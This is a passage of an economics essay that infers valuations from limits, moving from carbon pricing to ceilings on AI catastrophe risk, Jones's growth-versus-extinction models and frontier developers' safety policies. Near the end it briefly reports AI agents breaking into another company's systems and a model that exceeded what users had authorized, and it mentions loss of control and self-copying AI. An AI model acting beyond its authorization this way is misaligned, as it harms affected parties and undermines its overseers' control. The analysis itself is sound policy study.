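Governments have agreed on a warming limit but have mostly not charged emitters what it would cost to meet it. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and trading systems, which cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The average price on those emissions is nearly $21 a tonne, twice what it was a decade ago. The average across all emissions, with uncovered emissions priced at zero, is about $6.

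Estimates of the price needed for the Paris limits are several times higher. The latest full assessment by the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, put the marginal cost of staying below 2°C at about $90 a tonne in 2030 and $210 in 2050, in 2015 dollars. An international commission on carbon prices had earlier recommended $50 to $100 by 2030, in 2017 dollars. The IPCC's *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals* reports that these estimates vary widely between models, although all rise as the limit gets stricter.

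The gap is much smaller in some places than the averages suggest. Green Earth's *Carbon pricing revenues hit 107 billion in 2025* reports carbon prices from less than $1 a tonne in Indonesia to almost $170 in Norway. Brannvoll's *EU-ETS market policy driven* (2026) reports that European Union permits for December 2026 were trading at €78.50 in June. Most of the gap comes from emissions that have a very low price or none.

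Carbon prices also leave out a lot of climate policy. A ban on new coal plants or a subsidy for wind power costs money and cuts emissions without appearing in the $21. The IPCC chapter describes a study in which a moderate carbon price, a halt to new coal and strong support for clean technology together keep the extra cost of a slow start low, as long as the price rises after 2030. A low price today therefore doesn't prove that governments have given up on 2°C.

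Wake Smith draws a harsher conclusion from their behavior. He writes that when humanity is asked how much climate change it wants, its "revealed preference" has so far always been "more". On this view, the price governments actually charge reveals their valuation, and the Paris limit is not a real commitment.

The poker chips show why that inference is wrong. When the threshold was between 100 and 200, each chip within the range was worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the person who bought it. Most players refused to pay €1. An observer who treated the refusals as the group's revealed preference would conclude that the group valued a chip at less than €1, which is less than half its true value. Similarly, a country that suffers 2% of the world's climate damage and cares only about itself would charge $2 for a tonne that does $100 of damage. That price shows what the country will pay on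 its own, but not what it would pay under an agreement that also bound everyone else.

The price required by the Paris limit is no better as a valuation, because governments have announced the limit but not yet enforced it, so they haven't had to decide whether to keep it at that price. Some have dropped policies that cost much less. Canada ended its federal fuel charge in April 2025, as H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* (2026) reports, while remaining a party to the Paris Agreement.

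The European Union offers better evidence because it enforces a cap whose cost its governments can see. LSEG's *Year ahead and carbon markets summary* says political support for climate policy weakened in 2025, and the EU watered down its 2040 agreement while keeping the headline target of a 90% cut. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed changes to the carbon market. Neder's *EU ETS amendments* (2026), written for the campaign group Sandbag, says these changes would give companies more free permits and make the system less ambitious.

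Free permits mainly change who pays for the cap, and are little evidence of how much a tonne matters. If lawmakers loosened the cap because €80 was too much, that would be some evidence that they value avoiding another tonne at less than €80. Even then, they might be more worried about factories moving abroad, in which case part of the €80 would buy no reduction in world emissions.

### Adding politics to the account

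An economist can reply that credibility and agreement are further benefits. Keeping a promise has value if it makes the next one believable, and so does an agreement among parties that would otherwise do nothing. A complete account would put a price on both and add them to the value of the harm avoided. The government that refused the tenth steelworks an exemption would then look consistent, because it spent $80 million and got $50 million of cleaner air and $100 million of future investment.

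This seems right as a way to decide whether a limit is worth keeping. But it makes the value of the harm harder to infer, because the refusal now shows only that avoiding the harm and keeping credibility are together worth at least $80 a tonne. An analyst has to separate the two, for example by looking at requests for exemptions that would set no precedent. If the government grants those at $60 and refuses them at $40, it probably values avoiding a tonne at between $40 and $60.

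Without such evidence, the reply can explain any limit, since a high enough value of credibility would always justify the limit's cost. Carbon markets provide a rough check on whether credibility matters. CemNet's *Markets sharply lower on speculators reducing positions in fear of system changes* (2026) reports that the price of an EU permit for 2030 had fallen by €17 to €83 by early 2026. That fall would have reduced a company's incentive to build a clean furnace. Cheaper gas caused part of the fall, so lost confidence in the rules can't account for the full €17.

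Governments are also unlikely to lose credibility in proportion to how far they move a limit. Raising the warming limit from 2°C to 2.1°C might lose them nearly as much trust as raising it to 2.5°C, because people would expect another change. The loss would jump at the limit, as it did at the lake's threshold, so the shadow price would equal neither the marginal damage from warming nor the value of the trust.

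Counting everything a group accepted in a bargain can still show something about its valuation. To avoid their 25,000 tonnes, the anglers accepted $312,500 in pollution control and $1 million for a road and a clinic they didn't want. They must therefore value each tonne avoided at $52.50 or more, a lower bound close to their true figure of $60. The farmers and the doctors gave their votes for a limit they thought too strict, so their part in the same deal gives no such lower bound on what a cleaner river is worth to them.

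## The price implied by a ceiling on AI catastrophe

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Governments of 27 countries and the European Union said they would define thresholds too. The promises concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and risks such as terrorists using a model to make a biological weapon or people losing control of the model. A threshold stated as a ceiling on the probability of a catastrophe would have a shadow price like any other limit. To calculate it, an analyst needs the numerical ceiling, which developers have mostly not published, and a curve relating the cost of safety to the probability of catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

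### What developers and regulators have stated

A month after the summit, Koessler and colleagues distinguished two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. A capability threshold limits what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards, for example how well it can guide someone through making a weapon. They recommend choosing a risk threshold first, working out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and then relying mainly on tests for those capabilities. They consider estimates of the risk itself still too unreliable to settle a decision alone.

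Most regulators in other industries seem to have copied their risk thresholds from one another. Copying would be difficult for AI, partly because the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some rules also get much stricter as the number of deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear rule allows a probability of 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and divides it by 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. For 10 million deaths, the limit would be 1 in 100 quadrillion, which no one could verify. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a systematic weighing of costs and benefits instead, since its benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry.

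Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, cover eight kinds of risk, from weapons to discrimination, but leave the percentages in their examples blank. One example is AI that speeds up machine learning research by y%, with a z% increase in the likelihood of losing control. They call intolerable risks "absolute" and say no benefit could excuse a failure to make all "reasonable efforts" to avoid them. Taken literally, "absolute" gives safety lexical priority, but "reasonable" allows cost to be considered. For risks below the intolerable level, they want regulators to explain how to weigh harms against benefits.

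The EU has a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. The second draft, from December 2024, asked them to state the conditions under which they would stop developing or deploying a model because they could not keep its risk below an unacceptable level. A developer could state these conditions without giving a probability.

Most AI developers have not stated an explicit ceiling on the risk of catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies and found that none expresses its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. The tolerance is usually implicit in capability thresholds, many of which use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much uplift is meaningful.

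A few companies put numbers on severity. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which equates a death with $10 million. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is very roughly $100 million per victim. These ratios are exchange rates between two kinds of harm, and the drafters may have chosen the figures only because they are round. The ratios don't show what either company would spend to prevent the harm, because neither company states what probability of it would be acceptable.

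The gap remained in April 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) listed setting risk criteria and deciding which risks to accept among the areas with unsolved problems.

### An invented ceiling and its price

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe would kill 10 million people, and that holding its yearly probability at p costs $1 million/p a year. This cost curve has the same shape as the chemical plant's but is 10,000 times higher.

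A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 then costs $10 billion a year. Its shadow price is $100 trillion per catastrophe, or $10 million per life. A ceiling of 1 in 100,000 costs $100 billion a year and has a shadow price of $1 billion per life.

The price per life depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would instead kill all 8.2 billion people alive, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 still costs $10 billion a year, but the shadow price falls to about $12,000 per life. Someone who announced a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on "AI catastrophe" without defining the term could seem to value lives either about as highly as American regulators do or far less.

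The calculation also works in the other direction. A planner who values each of 8.2 billion lives at $10 million values avoiding extinction at $82 quadrillion. With the same cost curve, she chooses a yearly probability of

√($1 million ÷ $82 quadrillion) ≈ 3.5 in a million,

and spends about $290 billion a year. As at the plant, the $82 quadrillion is only a rate for tiny changes in probability.

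The $10 million per life is an American figure. If she used $1 million as a world average, she would accept a risk of about 11 in a million and spend $91 billion. If she also counted a trillion future people at $10 million each, she would accept a risk of only 0.3 in a million and spend about $3.2 trillion. Counting future people matters much less for a catastrophe that kills 10 million, because most future people could still be born.

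### A cost curve that nobody has measured

These answers all depend on the invented cost curve. On each of the three curves below, meeting a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on the probability costs $10 billion a year, so knowing that cost isn't enough to tell which curve applies. The curves differ in how much more it costs to reduce the risk tenfold. The middle columns assume 10 million deaths, and the last two assume extinction with each of today's lives valued at $10 million.

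| Cost of a tenfold cut in risk | Price per life at 1 in 10,000 | Price per life at 1 in 100,000 | Extinction risk the planner accepts | Her yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 times as much | $5 million | $160 million | 0.7 in a million | $120 billion |
| 10 times as much | $10 million | $1 billion | 3.5 in a million | $290 billion |
| 100 times as much | $20 million | $20 billion | 13 in a million | $550 billion |

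The implied price per life varies by a factor of four with a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, and by a factor of more than 100 with a ceiling of 1 in 100,000. The planner's choice of risk is less sensitive, but still varies by a factor of nearly 20.

There may also be a level below which no spending can reduce the risk. A ceiling below that level would have no shadow price, because the only way to meet it would be not to build the technology. That would mean giving up everything the technology would have brought.

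It may be impossible to draw the curve for safety spending alone. Lashkari points out in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast companies develop AI. If a company tests a model for six more months, it pays the testers' salaries, and users go without the model for those six months. The lost benefit to users could be much larger than the salaries.

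### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones has tried to estimate how much risk that lost growth would justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a draft that he later published in revised form, starts with a society that runs advanced AI for T years. AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. Society chooses T to maximize

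e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT).

The first factor is the probability of survival. c₀ is consumption today, and u(c) is the value of living for a year with consumption c, where death counts as zero. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so the discount rate makes no difference. Setting the slope to zero gives

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States it is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000. Jones takes g to be 10% and δ to be 1%, so the right side is 10. Society should therefore run AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

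How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to u. If γ is 2 or more, u has an upper limit.

| γ | Rise in consumption | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not run AI at all, whichever γ is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

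In this model, a ceiling on the total risk would have the same shadow price wherever it was set. Stopping AI a year earlier always gives up about 10% of consumption and avoids about a 1% risk of extinction, so each year of life saved costs ten times a year's consumption, whether the ceiling is 2% or 33%. Someone who inferred valuations from this price would conclude that the three societies in the table all value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption. That would be correct at the margin, but they would miss that one of the societies accepts a one in three chance of extinction.

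In Jones's second model, society grows at 2% a year without AI and chooses once, permanently, whether to adopt it. AI brings either 10% annual growth or a "singularity", which here means infinite consumption at once. It may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity and longer lives |
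|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If u has an upper limit, even infinite consumption adds little to a life that is already comfortable. Longer lives are a different kind of benefit, because a society that accepts a risk of death to reduce other deaths is trading lives for lives.

Jones prefers γ above 1, partly because he finds it unappealing that a society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for a singularity. Lashkari's slides contain evidence against this choice. Studies suggest that the value of a statistical life rises by 5% to 10% when income rises by 10%, which implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8 in Jones's model. With γ at 2, the value of life would rise by more than 20%. If the studies are right and still apply at incomes far above today's, the cautious rows of the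 table are wrong. Applying them at such incomes is a big assumption, because nobody has observed people with 55 times today's consumption.

Jones then gives the future more weight by lowering the discount rate. Without longer lives, the acceptable risk for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, and it tends to zero as the discount rate does, because more of the future is at stake. With longer lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

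The second result depends on adding up everyone's welfare. Jones illustrates it with a world that lasts 10,000 years and has a million births a year. Halving the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the population at which this world settles from 100 million to 200 million. Someone who wants the largest total welfare and doesn't discount the future would accept nearly a 50% chance of extinction for that doubling, but someone who cares about the future in another way, such as wanting humanity to survive, would not.

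It also depends on the choice being now or never. With a long future ahead, waiting 50 years to make AI safer would lose very little of the total, and Jones acknowledges that delay may be best if it reduces the risk. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds some of the missing options to his first model. If the economy also grows at 2% a year without AI, the best time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15 in a case where γ is close to 1. The post also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. The author later found an error in the code for a separate calculation of the best length of pause, and says that pausing is best in some cases once the error is corrected.

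### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given and asks what share of GDP should go toward making it safer. This requires a cost curve, and he assumes one:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here x is spending, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective spending is. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. A life is worth $10 million, and the welfare of future generations has zero weight.

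In Jones's model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Optimal spending rises to 29.5% when he counts a future population as large as today's. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in a third, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

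The cost per life saved, which economists use to assess safety regulations, suggests these figures are too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of GDP. Jones puts GDP at about $85,000 per person, so each person pays about $134,000 to reduce their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. That is about $40 million per life saved, four times the value of a life in the model.

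The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model treats the ten years as a single period and counts the lost consumption once, but it measures the value of a life in units of one year's consumption. If the loss counts in each of the ten years, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, because even the first dollars spent would save lives at a cost of around $25 million each. Counting future people as Jones does would bring the best level back to about 3% of GDP.

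The abstract of Jones's later chapter still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. That may be right for larger risks. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk over the decade were 5% and the other baseline assumptions held, optimal spending in the corrected model would be about 8% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. But Lashkari quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's complaint that many of the survey's questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective.

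The case for spending a few percent of GDP therefore depends on the risk being well above 1% or on safety work being more effective than Jones assumes, and there is little evidence about either.

### Releases that cannot be made smaller

In Jones's first model, society can stop AI at any moment, but real decisions come in larger steps. Koessler and colleagues think much of the risk could come from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model.

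Suppose a developer's existing models carry a yearly risk of 6 in 100,000 of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. A new model would add 5 in 100,000 and bring benefits worth $20 billion a year. A ceiling of 10 in 100,000 on the total risk forbids the release. Raising the ceiling by 1% would not change that, so the shadow price is zero. Raising it by 10% would allow the release, at a benefit of $40 million for each expected death. If the people who set the ceiling saw these figures and kept it for the sake of safety, they value a life at $40 million or more, even though the shadow price is zero.

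Refusing a very large benefit would be more informative. In Jones's second model, a society that turned down 10% growth because of a 10% risk of extinction would show that its γ was not close to 1, provided it believed both numbers and did not expect people to live longer. But the refusal would show only that its acceptable risk was below 10%, which is consistent with a γ of either 2 or 3.

### Capability thresholds and unreliable estimates

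To get a price from a capability threshold, an analyst needs to know how much risk crossing it would add. Suppose a threshold stops the release of a model worth $10 billion. If the release would have added 1 in 1,000 to the probability of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, stopping it costs $1 million per expected life saved. If it would have added 1 in 100,000, stopping it costs $100 million per expected life saved. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the risk from a weapon that no one has yet made with AI.

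Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy they mention is to ask different assessors about each step toward a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no assessor controls the final figure. But small errors multiply across the steps, so if an attack takes five steps and each assessor gives a probability that is 30% too low, the combined estimate is too low by a factor of about six.

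Raman and colleagues respond to the uncertainty by recommending margins of safety. For example, they would set a threshold for self-copying AI several levels before the point at which a model can copy itself. As with the safety margin at the plant, the cost of such a threshold partly reflects ignorance, in this case about how far apart those levels are.

### Many developers and one world

As with the 100 plants, separate ceilings do not limit the total risk. If 12 developers each had a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 in 830 a year. If they had to share one ceiling of 1 in 10,000 and each had the invented cost curve, each would have to spend $120 billion a year instead of $10 billion, and the shadow price would rise from $10 million to $1.4 billion per life.

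Some developers' policies add a further difficulty because they measure risk against what competitors are doing. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses in the policies of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's policy was that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would then be small.

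Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and terrorists need only one of them. The risk is 1 in 10,000 whether one company releases its model or both do. Each company expects the other to release, so each correctly calculates that its own release adds no risk. A ceiling on added risk, however strict, therefore binds neither company and has a shadow price of zero. Yet if both held back, the risk would disappear. Koessler and colleagues foresaw that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expected their competitors to do so. Raman and colleagues object that comparing each new model with existing ones lets the total risk grow without limit, especially when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because it then cannot withdraw the model.

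The law does little to fix a price. California requires large developers to publish their safety policies and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. At the invented ceiling of 1 in 10,000, letting the yearly risk rise by one in a million would save a developer about $99 million a year. A single $1 million fine would not deter a company that cared only about money, and it is too small to be a plausible measure of how much California values avoiding a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

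### What two companies did in 2026

Decisions made when costs or risks change are better evidence of a valuation than a published threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a safety policy that had committed it to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

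Anthropic's commitment to pause now depends on its competitive position, which is good evidence that the commitment does not have lexical priority over everything else. It is much weaker evidence of how Anthropic values avoiding a catastrophe, because a competitor changes both what a pause achieves and what it costs. Suppose a pause costs $5 billion. If Anthropic is far ahead, the pause might lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 1 in 10,000, at a cost of $5 million per life. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the pause might lower that probability by only 1 in 100,000, at $50 million per life. A company that always valued a life at $10 million would pause in the first case but not in the second, as the new policy allows.

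A company that cared mainly about its market share might adopt the same policy, because a company with a large lead loses little by pausing. The two motives would lead to different decisions if rivals agreed to pause as well, because the pause would then achieve more and each company would lose fewer customers. A company that still refused would have trouble attributing its refusal to its competitors' behavior.

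The revision also shows that observers could have learned little from the original pledge. A company that would pause at any cost and one that would pause only while it was ahead could have published the same pledge until pausing became expensive. The pledge might still have been useful as a commitment, but only while rivals expected the company to keep it.

By contrast, OpenAI dropped its plan in September 2026 to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public that October, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what users had authorized it to do.

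Here OpenAI seems to have responded to information about risk, since it had planned to release the model and changed its mind after the tests. It gave up some revenue, so not releasing the model was worth at least that much to it. That revenue is hard to estimate because customers could already buy the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI lost only the extra sales a better version would have brought, and perhaps only for a few months.

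OpenAI also gained more than public safety. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and a second uncontrolled release could have brought lawsuits, stricter regulation and lost customers. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product. Even if someone knew how many deaths were avoided, dividing the lost revenue by that number would count these other benefits as part of the value of life.

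An earlier decision about GPT-6 Astra fits the same pattern. On September 1, OpenAI classified it as the company's first model to reach "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its safety policy. Stelling and colleagues had described that policy as a commitment to halt further development at critical thresholds. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, but Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full abilities. Crossing the threshold therefore led OpenAI to restrict the model rather than cancel it. The restrictions presumably cost OpenAI some sales and lowered the risk, and an analyst who had both figures could calculate an average price for that step. To find the most OpenAI would pay, the analyst would also need to know which stricter options it had rejected as too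 costly.
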